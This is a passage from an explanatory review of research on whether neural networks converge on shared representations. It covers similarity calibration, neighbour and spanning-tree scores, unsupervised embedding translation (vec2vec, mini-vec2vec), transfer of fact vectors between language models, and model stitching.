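With effective dimensions of 50 and 200 and 1,024 inputs, that is 100/1,023, or about 0.10.

A language model's layer 20 might match a vision model best and have a chance level of 0.10, while its layer 3 matches poorly but has a chance level of 0.40. The highest score would then come from layer 20 with the real captions but from layer 3 with shuffled captions, so the procedure would compare one layer's score with another layer's chance level. If the highest chance level grows faster with model size than the highest real score does, the calibrated trend can turn downwards even if real similarity does not fall. Neighbour overlap avoids this problem because its chance level is the same at every layer. The procedure could therefore be the cause of the contrast between CKA and neighbour overlap.

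Shi and colleagues checked this on four families of language models. They measured a trend as the rank correlation between a score and the size of the language model, averaged over the vision models.

| Family | Parameters | CKA trend, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
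| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In Pythia, where the trend survived, the best CKA score rose by 0.024 with each doubling in model size, while the threshold rose by only 0.006. In the other three families, the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the score. When Shi and colleagues chose the layer in advance, either halfway through the model or at the end, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence is an open question.

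That conclusion seems right, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The reversal on LLaMA-1 rests on only three model sizes, too few for any trend to reach statistical significance, since the smallest possible p-value is 1/6. Choosing the best layer is also not the whole explanation, because calibrating each layer pair before taking the maximum also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, to −0.88. Shi and colleagues had predicted that it would not.

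They also found that the BLOOMZ trends at half depth reverse if unusually large vector entries are not capped. Huh and colleagues had capped these entries and then scaled each vector to length 1 before comparing anything. After subtracting the average shuffled score, the trends were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap with the cap, and −1.00 and −0.92 without it. Capping is reasonable, since a few huge entries can dominate every distance. But the neighbour trend, which both the Platonic and the Aristotelian hypotheses rely on, can change direction with a choice that most readers would skip over. This result covers one model family at one depth, and nobody yet knows how common such reversals are.

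### More neighbours to choose from

When there are only 1,024 captions to choose from, the ten nearest to a given caption are not very close to it. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev, Ginosar and Efros enlarged the pool to a million Wikipedia items and then to 15 million items from the web. Neighbour overlap between a vision model (DINOv2) and a language model (OpenLLaMA) fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 at k = 1.

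They illustrate the problem with a captioned picture of a car. In a small gallery, the nearest picture and the nearest caption may both belong to the only other car. In a large gallery, the vision model's nearest picture shows a car in the same pose, while the language model's nearest caption describes a car of the same make, in any pose. Both neighbours are closer than before, but they no longer belong to the same item. Most of the matches that remained among millions of items were near-duplicates that the team had failed to remove.

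The scores were still far above the overlap expected by chance, which is tiny in such a large gallery. Koepke and colleagues argue that chance isn't the relevant standard, because two identical representations would agree about neighbours in a gallery of any size. Pairs of models with the same kind of input, either two language models or two vision models, came much closer to full agreement, with an overlap that stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 as the gallery grew.

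With a million items and k = 10, stronger language models were also no longer clearly more similar to the vision model. The link with language skill returned when k was raised to 10,000, a hundredth of the gallery, and at that proportion the overlap stayed stable at every gallery size. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about a hundredth, so Koepke and colleagues argue that the "local" similarity in the Aristotelian hypothesis is really agreement about broad categories.

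The researchers ruled out several simpler explanations. The pattern stayed the same when they chose the layers afresh for each gallery size, applied calibration, or changed the models. When another AI model wrote descriptions of around 500 words for the million pictures, the overlap was higher at every gallery size but still fell as the gallery grew. Comparisons of text with video or audio gave similar results, except that even in a small gallery the link with language skill was weak for video and absent for audio.

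Shi and colleagues reply that a larger gallery poses a harder question. With k fixed, every added item can push the boundary of the neighbourhood inwards, so the score tests finer and finer distinctions, and a fall is at least partly a change of scale. They enlarged a gallery of captioned photographs from 256 to 16,384 items and measured how fast the overlap at k = 10 fell for different kinds of pairs. Their slopes translate into these losses:

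| Pair | Loss of overlap with each doubling of the gallery |
|---|---|
| Unrelated networks | 50% |
| Vision model and language model | about 33% |
| Two vision models | about 14% |
| Same language model, different random starts | under 1% |

For the image-text pairs, the median overlap fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. As in the other study, scores barely changed with gallery size when k was a fixed share of the gallery.

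The two teams therefore agree on the facts. Because the test has become stricter, a fall in overlap alone does not show that two models represent items differently. But overlap fell much less for vision pairs and language pairs on the same test, so the fine-grained difference between image and text representations is real. The 2024 trend still holds for coarse agreement about which items are in roughly the closest 1%.

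Another criticism from Koepke and colleagues concerns the score more than the models. Outside a dataset, one picture has many possible captions and one caption fits many pictures. They used one collection with 11 captions for each picture and another with 12 pictures for each text, and the overlap fell as they added these alternatives. Part of the reason is that a picture's nearest neighbours may all be other pictures for the same text, while the text has no alternative versions near it. A version of the score that used a fixed radius instead of a fixed number of neighbours stayed stable.

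### Newer models and longer captions

If language skill drives similarity to vision models, better language models should follow the trend seen in the 2024 models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models in the original set-up, including recent ones that beat the strongest 2024 model on at least one benchmark. They fitted a line to the older models and checked how well it predicted the newer ones.

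On four tests, covering science questions, school mathematics, general knowledge and logic, the line predicted the newer models' similarity less accurately than guessing their average would have. R² was between −1.75 and −0.58, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is as good as guessing the average. Leaving out models with extra training in following instructions or reasoning didn't improve the fit. The line partly carried over on HellaSwag, the everyday-scene benchmark from 2024, and on plain text prediction, with R² of 0.30 and 0.49 respectively.

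This is good evidence that similarity does not keep rising with every kind of ability, but weaker evidence of a final ceiling. Logic puzzles, like arithmetic, may depend little on what pictures contain, and the trend partly continued on the benchmarks closest to plain language modelling. The team also held the vision side fixed. They saw the same levelling-off with four sizes of DINOv2, but did not test newer vision and language models increasing in size together.

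To find out what image and language models share, Koepke and colleagues gave a long description to each picture in ImageNet, which is sorted into a thousand classes. They used the similarity between two good vision models as a ceiling. Image-text similarity reached 83–92% of that ceiling when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% when measured by RSA.

The two percentages differ because CKA gives most of its weight to the few directions along which the vectors vary most, while RSA counts the ordering of every pair of distances equally. RSA between images and text was 0.75 with only the three strongest directions in each model, and 0.55 with all of them. Adding the weaker directions barely lowered RSA between two vision models or between two language models. Each kind of model therefore arranges the finer detail consistently, but vision and language models arrange it differently. Koepke and colleagues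 compare this to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea of the *Umwelt*, the world as one species perceives it.

However, within single classes, where only fine detail can matter, image-text RSA reached 77–85% of the vision ceiling, a larger share than for the whole collection. Two vision models may agree less about the order within a class, which would make the ceiling easier to approach. Even so, the result suggests that the disagreement does not simply grow as the comparison gets finer.

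As in 2024, longer descriptions raised similarity, but the gains stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words. Koepke and colleagues argue that the terse Wikipedia captions limited what Gröger and colleagues could detect. With richer captions for the same pictures, calibrated image-text CKA rose from 0.66 to 0.82. Overall similarity is therefore well above chance, but whether it increases with model size remains open.

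### Spanning trees

Gröger and colleagues compared neighbour overlap, which is local and ignores exact distances, with scores such as CKA, which are global and depend on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that these scores differ in two ways. The trend may have disappeared under CKA because CKA depends on exact distances, rather than because it is global. Separating the two explanations requires a global score that ignores exact distances.

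They used the minimum spanning tree, the cheapest way to connect all the inputs. Start with no links. Add the shortest possible link, then the next shortest, and skip any link between two inputs that already have a connection through others. With n inputs this gives n − 1 links. The score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common:

tree overlap = |T_A ∩ T_B| / (n − 1)

For example, in the imaginary network A from the first section, the inputs lie along a line in the order cat, dog, horse, car, lorry, so the tree links each input to the next. In network B, the order is cat, horse, dog, car, lorry.

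| Tree of network A | Tree of network B |
|---|---|
| cat–dog | cat–horse |
| dog–horse | horse–dog |
| horse–car | dog–car |
| car–lorry | car–lorry |

The trees share dog–horse and car–lorry, two links out of four, so the overlap is 0.5.

You et al. computed tree overlap for the 204 pairs of models and calibrated it with shuffled captions. Tree overlap was above chance for every pair and generally rose with model size, as neighbour overlap did. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.968.

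Next they brought distances back in. For each shared link or shared neighbour, they gave full credit only if the two networks agreed on its length, after putting both on a common scale:

credit = exp( −|log d_A − log d_B| / τ )

In this formula τ is a tolerance, unrelated to the threshold in null calibration. If the lengths differ by 10%, the link gets a credit of 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost nothing at τ = 0.01. Average scores necessarily fell as the tolerance shrank, and at τ = 0.01 only 5.8% of the neighbour score and 5.5% of the tree score remained. More informatively, the rise with model size also flattened, at about the same rate for both scores. Videos with text showed the same pattern. You et al. conclude that networks converge much more on structure, both local and global, than on geometry.

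The global half of that conclusion has a weakness, because tree overlap is mostly neighbour overlap at k = 1. This explains the correlation of 0.968. Each input's link to its nearest neighbour is always in the tree, because it is the shortest link that connects the input to anything else. In network A, three of the four links are nearest-neighbour links, and only horse–car joins separate groups. Shi and colleagues prove that nearest-neighbour links make up at least half of any tree. In the real image and language models, they made up about 85% of each tree and about 88% of the links that two trees shared.

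The remaining links join separate groups and are the real test of global structure. In at least 93% of model pairs, the two models shared more of these links than chance would predict. It is unclear whether larger models share more of them. In the BLOOMZ family, the trend at the last layer was 0.57, with a p-value of 0.23.

### Ordering the criteria

Shi and colleagues suggest that the four studies seem to conflict because their tests differ in strength. One test is stronger than another if every pair of networks that passes it must also pass the other. This is the main line of their ordering, from strongest to weakest, leaving out some intermediate steps:

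| What two networks must share | A change that would not matter | Related score |
|---|---|---|
| All distances | none | none of the main scores |
| All distances, up to scale | doubling every distance | CKA |
| The order of all distances | squaring every distance | RSA |
| Each input's ranking of the others | doubling every distance and then squaring those around each input | none of the main scores |
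| Each input's k nearest neighbours | swapping the first and second neighbour | neighbour overlap |

Ranking distances separately for each input is weaker than ranking all distances together, because it doesn't show how the distances around one input compare with those around another. The order of all distances also determines the spanning tree, but the tree and the neighbour sets don't determine each other, so neither can be ranked as stronger. The idealised form of the Platonic hypothesis belongs at the top of the table, but its evidence comes from the bottom row.

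The ordering holds strictly only for perfect agreement, and real scores are never perfect. Two networks can pass a lenient test near the top but fail a demanding one near the bottom. For instance, two unrelated but very wide networks can have a raw CKA close to 1 and a neighbour overlap no better than chance.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) similarly argues that nobody can judge the Platonic hypothesis until its supporters say what they are comparing, on which inputs, and which differences they count as irrelevant.

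### Which disagreements are left

Some of the conflict between these studies is only apparent. Gröger et al. found that neighbourhoods converge, and Koepke et al. found that only coarse structure does. These findings are compatible because a neighbourhood of ten among 1,024 items is itself coarse structure. You et al. found global convergence where Gröger et al. found only local convergence, but the global score in You et al. is based mostly on nearest neighbours, so it largely measures local structure too.

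Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, found that language models agree more on global structure than on local structure. They compared 16 language models with one another, using a form of RSA that can concentrate on nearby pairs of sentences or spread its weight over all pairs. On ordinary web text, the correlation was about 0.10 among the closest neighbours, with neighbourhoods of 0.5% of the sentences, and about 0.53 over all pairs. This doesn't contradict the Aristotelian hypothesis, though it may seem to. As Wu and Khosla point out, their result concerns the level of agreement at one time, whereas Gröger and colleagues asked which kind of agreement grows with capability. Some of the difference between the two correlations probably also comes from the arithmetic, since nearby pairs have similar distances and a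 little noise is enough to scramble their order.

*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) prefers local scores because of the calibrated results. This is sensible because local scores are less sensitive to width, but it does not settle whether global similarity grows. The evidence on that question conflicts. Calibrating the best layer's score mostly removes the trend, calibrating a fixed layer's score keeps its direction, and the way researchers prepare the vectors can reverse it.

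Researchers also disagree about how image and language models differ. Both the Aristotelian account and that of You and colleagues suggest that the models share relations but differ in distances, like the imaginary networks A and C, which had the same neighbours at different spacings. If that were the main difference, stretching one model's distances without changing their order should bring them close to the other model's. Shi and colleagues tried this on 136 pairs. After allowing for a change of scale and a constant shift, the best such stretch typically explained about 0.1% or less of the remaining discrepancy. So image and language models differ mostly in which distances are larger, rather than in how much larger they are.

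Shi and colleagues describe a test that gives some idea of how coarse the shared layout is. In it, Schnaus and colleagues matched pictures to captions without any paired examples, by rotating one model's cloud of points onto the other's. On average, the correct match ranked behind 15% of the candidates, compared with 50% for random guessing and 0.06% for CLIP, which learned from pairs. A version of CKA with a chance level of zero predicted the success of this matching better than neighbour overlap did, so the global layout holds usable information even if it is doubtful that layouts become more similar as models get larger.

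Nobody has yet shown whether the fine-grained gap between image and text models will narrow as both improve. Shi and colleagues propose measuring how agreement changes with model size at several ratios of k to gallery size, which would show whether larger models agree more about close neighbours or only about broad categories.

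## Translating and swapping internal states between language models

Researchers can test whether two models share structure by putting one model's representation in place of the other's, as in stitching, and checking whether the result is still right. This test is stricter than any similarity score. Researchers at Cornell have translated text vectors between models without any examples of which vectors correspond, and a Stanford group has moved the internal state for a single fact from one language model into another. Both results are evidence of shared structure, though only for models that handle text.

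### Translation without a dictionary

A text embedding is one vector that represents a whole passage. Search systems use embeddings because a good embedding model places passages with similar meanings close together. Two models usually give the same passage quite different vectors, but finding a map between the models is routine if you have both vectors for several thousand passages. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, mapped between models without such pairs, using a method called vec2vec. They embedded a million short passages with one model and a different million with another, all from a collection of search questions and Wikipedia answers, and gave vec2vec only the two sets of vectors.

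The only remaining clue is the shape of the two clouds of points. If we had two unlabelled maps of the same country, one of them upside down and each showing a different sample of houses, we could still match the towns. This would work only because the clusters of houses have the same arrangement on both maps.

Vec2vec gives each model an input adapter A, a small network that converts its embeddings into vectors in a common space, and an output adapter B that converts them back. A network T, which both models share, works on the vectors in between. The translation of an embedding u from model 1 to model 2 is

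F₁(u) = B₂(T(A₁(u)))

With B₁ in place of B₂, the same route should return the original embedding, and a reconstruction loss penalises any difference.

The adversarial loss uses a discriminator, a network trained to tell translated embeddings from the target model's real ones. The translator learns to produce embeddings that the discriminator cannot tell from real ones. Other discriminators do the same in the common space, so that vectors from the two models become indistinguishable there. However, the translated and real embeddings can match as a whole even when individual passages are mapped to the wrong vectors.

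The cycle-consistency loss therefore penalises any change to an embedding after it is translated to the other model and back. This still allows some wrong translations, such as one that swaps passages about cats with passages about lorries on the way out and swaps them again on the way back. A last loss penalises such swaps by requiring the similarities between translated passages to be consistent with those in the target space. All of these components seem necessary. For one pair of models, vec2vec translated 91% of passages correctly, and removing any one of the cycle loss, the similarity loss or the discriminators in the common space reduced this to zero.

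### How accurate the translations are

Jha and colleagues tested five embedding models in all 20 ordered pairs. For each translated embedding, they ranked 8,192 real embeddings from the target model by similarity and looked for the correct passage.

Six of the 20 pairs are little evidence of convergence because they combine three models that all build on BERT, an older language model. The embeddings of these three models largely match without any translation, probably because they inherited much of their geometry from BERT. The other 14 pairs combine models with different backbones, which are the language models they were built on.

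| Test | Correct passage ranked first | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Same backbone, no translation | 99–100% | 8,192 |
| Different backbones, no translation | 0% | 8,192 |
| Different backbones, vec2vec | 82–100% | 8,192 |
| The same translators on tweets | 53–100% | 800 |
| The same translators on medical records | 1–60% | 8,192 |
| From CLIP to text-only models | 0–72% | 8,192 |
| From text-only models to CLIP | 0–35% | 8,192 |

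For the pairs with different backbones, the translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.74 to 0.87 with the correct ones, where 1 means the same direction. These averages mean little by themselves, and the ranking is much better evidence, because embeddings from one model tend to have a large component in common, so even unrelated passages can have a high cosine. A rival method, which had the advantage of using the same passages in both models, reached 0.85 on some pairs and still identified almost no passages.

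The poor results on medical records are partly due to the translators, which were trained only on questions and Wikipedia text. For one pair of BERT-based models, the untranslated embeddings already identified 98% of the records correctly, and translating them with vec2vec reduced that to 54%. CLIP is a harder case because it learned from images as well as text, so its geometry may really differ.

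Training was also unreliable. When the two models had different backbones, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy within a fixed training budget, compared with 14 of 15 for BERT-based models. The main results come from the best of several runs. The method also needs a lot of data. For one pair, cutting the source model's embeddings from a million to 50,000 lowered accuracy from 92% to 81%, and cutting them to 10,000 lowered it to 1%.

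Jha and colleagues took their results as support for their Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, networks with the same objective and modality, but different data and architectures, converge on a universal space, and a translation between them can be learned without paired examples. It is stronger than the 2024 hypothesis because it includes a working translation, but much narrower because it leaves out models with different objectives or kinds of input. They also showed that someone who steals a database of embeddings from an unknown model could translate them for a known model and use existing tools to reconstruct parts of the text. For some pairs of models, this revealed something about as many as 80% of a sample of company emails.

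### A simpler map works better

A flexible translator might succeed partly because of its flexibility rather than because the models share a geometry. Dar (2025) tested this in *mini-vec2vec* by allowing little more than a rotation. The method sorts each model's embeddings into 20 clusters and computes how similar the clusters are to one another. It then looks for the pairing of clusters across models that best matches the two sets of similarities. The paired clusters serve as landmarks. A passage close to landmarks 3 and 8 and far from landmark 15 in one model probably resembles passages in the same position in the other.

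Dar repeats the clustering 30 times to reduce errors, then pairs each passage with the average of the 50 passages whose positions are most similar. These rough pairs are enough to calculate a first rotation. The method then repeatedly rotates the embeddings, finds each one's new neighbours in the other model, and recalculates the rotation.

On the same 20 pairs of models, the correct passage ranked first 96% to 100% of the time. Accuracy on vec2vec's weakest pair rose from 82% to 96%. The procedure used 60,000 passages and took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, compared with one to seven days on a graphics processor for vec2vec. For one pair, it occasionally settled on a worse solution with about 90% accuracy, but using more clusters made this rarer.

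So the relation between these embedding spaces is close to a rotation, and vec2vec's failed runs reflect a difficult training method more than a lack of shared structure. But the match is far from exact. After Dar subtracted each model's average vector, which removes the common component that inflates cosines, the final cosine similarities were only 0.49 to 0.71. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. Unrelated vectors in 768 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so that is close enough to pick one passage out of 8,192, but the two models can still differ considerably in detail.

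The rotation cannot always be found without known pairs. In *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026) trained pairs of identical image classifiers, rotated one network's cloud of points until its dense regions lay over the other's, and used that rotation to stitch the two networks together. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the hybrid reached 72.8% accuracy, against 73.5% for a rotation calculated from known pairs. With a hundred classes, the scores were 31.2% and 34.5%. For CLIP and for English and French word vectors, the method often still needed some known pairs. Such a failure is weak evidence that no good rotation exists, because the search may have got stuck.

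Other researchers have since used rotations beyond text embeddings. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) applies mini-vec2vec to recordings from different people's brains. In *DuoJEPA* (2026), a rotation captures most of the linear relation between embedding spaces of different modalities.

### Moving France into another model

An embedding model produces vectors as its final output, but the vectors inside a language model that writes text are intermediate results that normally only its own later layers use. In *Plato’s Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether another model's later layers could use them too.

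The test relies on a common account of how language models recall facts. As a model reads "The capital of France is", its early and middle layers build a vector at the word "France" that works like a key. Later layers use this key to look up "Paris", which is stored in the weights.

The researchers give the recipient model the prompt "The capital of Germany is", which it would normally complete with "Berlin". They take the vector that a different model, the donor, computed at "France", rotate and rescale it, and put it in place of the recipient's own vector at "Germany". The rest of the recipient runs as usual, with its weights unchanged. If the swap works, the recipient outputs "Paris".

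The map has a simple formula:

ẑ_B = μ_B + s · R(z_A − μ_A)

Here z_A is the donor's vector, μ_A and μ_B are the donor's and recipient's average vectors, R is the rotation (which may include a reflection), and s is a number that adjusts the overall spread. For an invented example in two dimensions, suppose the donor's vector for France is (3, 1) and the donor's average is (1, 1). Subtracting the average gives (2, 0). If R is a quarter turn anticlockwise and s is 1/2, rotating gives (0, 2) and scaling gives (0, 1). Adding the recipient's average, say (5, 5), gives (5, 6), which is the vector to insert.

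Cheng and colleagues calculated R directly, as the rotation that brings the donor's vectors closest to the recipient's on fewer than 5,000 facts. They started with 8,800 facts of 16 kinds, such as capitals and authors, and kept only those that both models in a pair could recall. They split the facts by subject, so a country used to fit the rotation never appeared in the test. They used a separate set of facts to choose which layers to connect.

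The 12 models came from eight families, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, and had between 1.5 and 27 billion parameters. Success rates across 20 pairs ranged from 34% to 46%, with a median of 41%. The controls, which included random rotations and rotations fitted to shuffled facts, did not exceed 2.2% for any pair.

The 41% should be compared with 55%, the median share of cases in which the answer changed to "Paris" when the researchers inserted the recipient's own vector for France. One likely reason this rate isn't higher is that a single swap leaves traces of Germany elsewhere, since the model may already have copied information from "Germany" to the word "is" in earlier layers. For individual donor-recipient pairs, the donor's vector was about 60% to 93% as effective as the recipient's own.

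More flexible maps seldom did better than the rotation. Ridge regression, which can stretch and skew as well as rotate, did significantly better for one pair and worse for 11, as did a small trained neural network. Regression did worse partly because it tends to pull its predictions towards the average, which changes their length. With its predictions rescaled, it did better than the rotation for four pairs and worse for three. Wasserstein Procrustes, an existing method for finding rotations without knowing which points correspond, did worse in 16 of 20 cases.

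Rotations can also be chained. Translating from model A to model C through model B retained a median of 99% of the accuracy of translating directly. If A and C shared structure that B lacked, the indirect route should have lost more accuracy, so the result fits one common layout better than separate similarities between pairs of models. Much of what the models share also fits into relatively few dimensions. A rotation limited to the 256 directions along which each model's vectors vary most, out of thousands in a typical layer, kept a median of 74% of the full rotation's accuracy.

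Cheng and colleagues use the term "dark memories" for facts that a model stores but fails to recall. Giving the model a rotated vector from another model led it to the right answer for 18% of these facts. Control methods recovered 1.1% or less, according to EconoTimes' *Stanford Team Uses Plato’s Key to Transfer AI Signals* (2026). Cheng and colleagues infer that recall can fail because the key used to retrieve a fact is poor, even though the fact is in the weights.

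Another possible explanation is that the donor's vector already contains some information about the answer. A middle-layer vector at "France" might already partly encode "Paris", leaving the recipient less to look up. The controls' low scores do not rule this out. It would considerably weaken the claim about dark memories, but it matters less for convergence, because the recipient would still be using another model's information correctly after only a rotation.

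### What a rotation preserves

A rotation leaves all lengths and angles unchanged. For any two vectors x and y,

⟨Rx, Ry⟩ = ⟨x, y⟩

Since the scale factor s is the same for every vector, the complete map multiplies all distances by s. It cannot move France closer to Italy while moving it away from Spain. If a rotation and one scale factor carried the donor's vectors exactly onto the recipient's, the models would agree on every distance up to scale, and their CKA, RSA and neighbour overlap would all equal 1. (When the recipient's layer is narrower, the map also has to drop some of the donor's directions, so this holds only for what remains.)

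In practice the fit is approximate, so successful swaps do not prove that all the distances agree. They are still better evidence than a similarity score.

A swap succeeds only if the transferred vector identifies the particular item. A vector that contained only "European country" would not make the recipient model answer "Paris". Neighbour overlap, by contrast, can be well above chance when two models' representations match only on broad categories, as Koepke and colleagues found for images and text. Like stitching, the swap also tests whether the recipient can use the vector.

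The other reason is that the rotation works for subjects that weren't used to fit it. A rotation between two layers of 4,096 units has about 8.4 million free parameters, half as many as an unrestricted linear map, and only a few thousand facts to determine them, so success on those facts alone would prove little. The rotation can work for new subjects only if the arrangement of the old ones predicts where the new ones belong.

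### When a successful swap misleads

Stitching experiments suggest that a hybrid network can be accurate even if the two original networks represent inputs differently. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that feeding the output of one small image classifier's late layers into much earlier layers of another could still give high accuracy. They suspected that the stitching map was producing a different representation from the one the receiving layers normally get, but one that gave similar results.

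Smith and colleagues, who had stitched a network for colours into one for digits, also cut a digit classifier in two and rejoined the halves with a map trained on shifted labels, so that a picture of a 0 had to be classified as a 1, a 1 as a 2, and so on. When the cut was in the later layers, the rejoined network performed about as well as the intact one, although the intact network clearly represents a 0 and a 1 differently. In another experiment, they joined a classifier of photographs to one trained on recordings of ten kinds of birdsong. The hybrid sorted ten classes of photographs into the ten birdsong categories with 88% accuracy, higher than the 78% that the birdsong network achieved on birdsong.

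As in the colour experiment, well-separated clusters seem to be enough for hybrids to work. Accuracy fell when Smith and colleagues made clusters of random noise overlap more. They argue that a shared model of reality cannot explain their results, because random noise does not represent anything real, and that working hybrids alone cannot support the Platonic hypothesis.

This is a serious objection to inferring shared content from classifiers with ten classes, but it is much weaker against the language-model tests. Smith and colleagues trained their map to do the task and tested it on the same ten classes, so it could learn any assignment of clusters to labels, including an absurd one. In Plato's Key, an arbitrary assignment of countries to countries would not help with a country outside the training set, and the shuffled controls confirm this. Mini-vec2vec has no correct assignments to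 learn from, yet it picks the right passage out of thousands.

The way researchers fit the map also matters. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) compares maps trained on the task with maps fitted directly to the receiving network's representations, and finds that the task-trained ones fail basic sanity checks. Plato's Key and mini-vec2vec both use direct fitting, but it can still give misleading results. In another experiment, Smith and colleagues paired pictures of clothes with pictures of digits by the positions of their vectors and fitted a map to those pairs. A network that drew digits could then turn the output of a network that encoded clothes into images that looked like digits, even though no digit was the correct one for a coat. The language-model tests have a correct answer for each item, which protects them from this problem more than direct fitting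 does.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* argues that stitching can succeed even when the two networks ignore different information, and this part of the objection also applies to swaps. Two models could both produce "Paris" from a vector for France and still represent France's relation to Belgium differently. Plato's Key therefore supports the claim that models share a code for retrieving certain facts, but not that they represent countries identically.

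### Shared text and narrow tests

The models in both studies learned from much the same text, which developers collect largely from the public web. A sentence about the capital of France, for example, is likely to be in every model's training data. Two models' representations could therefore match because of this shared text, regardless of what the world is like.

The data from Plato's Key allow a rough check on one version of this objection, that the transfers depend on developers reusing their own data and methods. In nine of the 20 pairs, both models come from the same family, and the median success rate is 43%. For the 11 pairs from different families, it is 40%. Sharing a developer seems to make little difference, although different developers' data also overlap. The finding that these models' representations are interchangeable stands even if the objection is right, but the objection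 undermines the inference that the models share a model of reality, because none of these tests can separate the structure of the world from the structure of what people write about it. The result isn't trivial even if it comes from shared text, since Nielsen and colleagues proved that networks trained on the same task can perform equally well with unrelated layouts.

The tests are also narrow. Embedding models are all trained to place passages with similar meanings close together, so some agreement about distances is expected. The models in Plato's Key were not trained to arrange countries in any particular way, so their agreement is stronger evidence, but the test covered only facts with short answers that both models already knew. Koepke and colleagues make a similar complaint about translation and matching across modalities, where the successes come from restricted settings such as image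 collections with a hundred classes. For text models, there is good evidence that simple factual knowledge has a largely common geometry, but these tests don't show whether a rotation could also carry over a half-finished argument, a plan or a preference.

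## Networks with the same outputs and different internals

When a vector from one language model makes another model answer "Paris", the second model can use the vector, but the two models may not have computed it in the same way. Similarity scores can't settle this either, because networks with very different units and weights can produce the same distances between inputs. To find out how alike two networks are inside, researchers have to compare their units, their features and the steps they take to reach an answer.

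### Units that recur

In 2015, Li and colleagues matched units across networks and found that some had close counterparts and others had none. In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Dravid and colleagues found units that respond to the same parts of the same pictures in vision models with different designs and training methods, including some that generate images. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee and colleagues compared five language models trained from different random starts and found that only 1% to 5% of units consistently responded to the same inputs across models. Most of those units had a clear meaning.

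Such a low share doesn't prove that the models differ much, since they could hold the same information along rotated axes. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, avoided this problem by splitting up each model's table of similarities instead of its units. They gave 162 vision models the same 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and used each model's second-to-last layer to compute the similarity S of every pair. They then looked for 50 dimensions that together reproduce the table. Each dimension k assigns a number w of zero or more to every photograph, so that

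S(i, j) ≈ Σₖ wᵢₖ · wⱼₖ

In an invented example, one dimension is high for animals and gives 0.8 to a dog, 0.9 to a wolf and 0 to a lorry. It adds 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9) to the similarity of dog and wolf and nothing to that of dog and lorry. These numbers describe photographs rather than a network's units, so they can be compared across models of any design.

For every two models, Mahner and colleagues matched the dimensions one to one and measured how well the values in each matched pair agreed, correcting for chance. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its matches in the other 161 models. The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeating the analysis on a single model gave agreement of only about 0.84, so the most universal dimensions reached 64% of the realistic maximum.

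The researchers also asked people to look at the photographs that scored highest on 1,059 of the dimensions. People could recognise no theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. About 80% of the most universal ones grouped objects by meaning, such as animals or food, sometimes together with a similar appearance. However, dimensions peculiar to one model contributed as much to its table of similarities as the universal ones did, so they should not be dismissed as noise.

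A model's average universality had almost no correlation with its accuracy (−0.04) or its number of parameters (0.08). This fits poorly with the Platonic hypothesis, which predicts that larger and better models have more similar representations. Architecture made no significant difference among 64 models trained on ImageNet, and neither did training on a much larger version of ImageNet.

Some of these null results are weak. A comparison of CLIP with two related training methods used only nine models, and the estimated effect was large but not statistically significant. The training task did matter among 25 networks with the same design and training images, where those trained to recognise objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than those trained on simpler operations, such as removing noise. Very narrow data may matter too, since a network trained only on faces scored 0.056, about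 half the score of similar networks trained on varied objects. I take these results to mean that no single factor explains universality, though individual factors may affect it.

Mahner and colleagues suggest that the universal dimensions reflect the visual world itself. Their evidence is that models with more universal dimensions better predicted both the activity of cells in monkeys' visual cortex and people's judgments of which object is the odd one out. But they point out that these models were built for tasks people find useful, and that the test used only everyday objects.

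### One skull, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest case of networks with identical behaviour and different internals. The paper starts with Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing their favourites from 15 variants in each generation. A small network generated each picture by computing the colour of every pixel from its position. Random mutations changed the network's weights and occasionally added units, and one line of descent ended in a picture of a roughly symmetrical skull.

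Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network as an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation. They then took a second network with the same design but random weights and trained it in the usual way to reproduce the colour of every pixel. After 100,000 steps, the two networks' skull images looked identical.

Since the only input is a position, each unit's activity can also be drawn as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers and later units build on it, with separate units for the eyes, nose and mouth. The pictures from the trained network are a disorderly patchwork in every layer, and the two halves of the face become symmetrical only at the output.

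Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time. In the bred network, changing one weight opens and closes the skull's mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, such changes only distort the picture. The team calls the trained network's organisation fractured, because separate pieces do what one piece could do, and entangled, because changing one feature disturbs others. They call the opposite a unified, factored representation.

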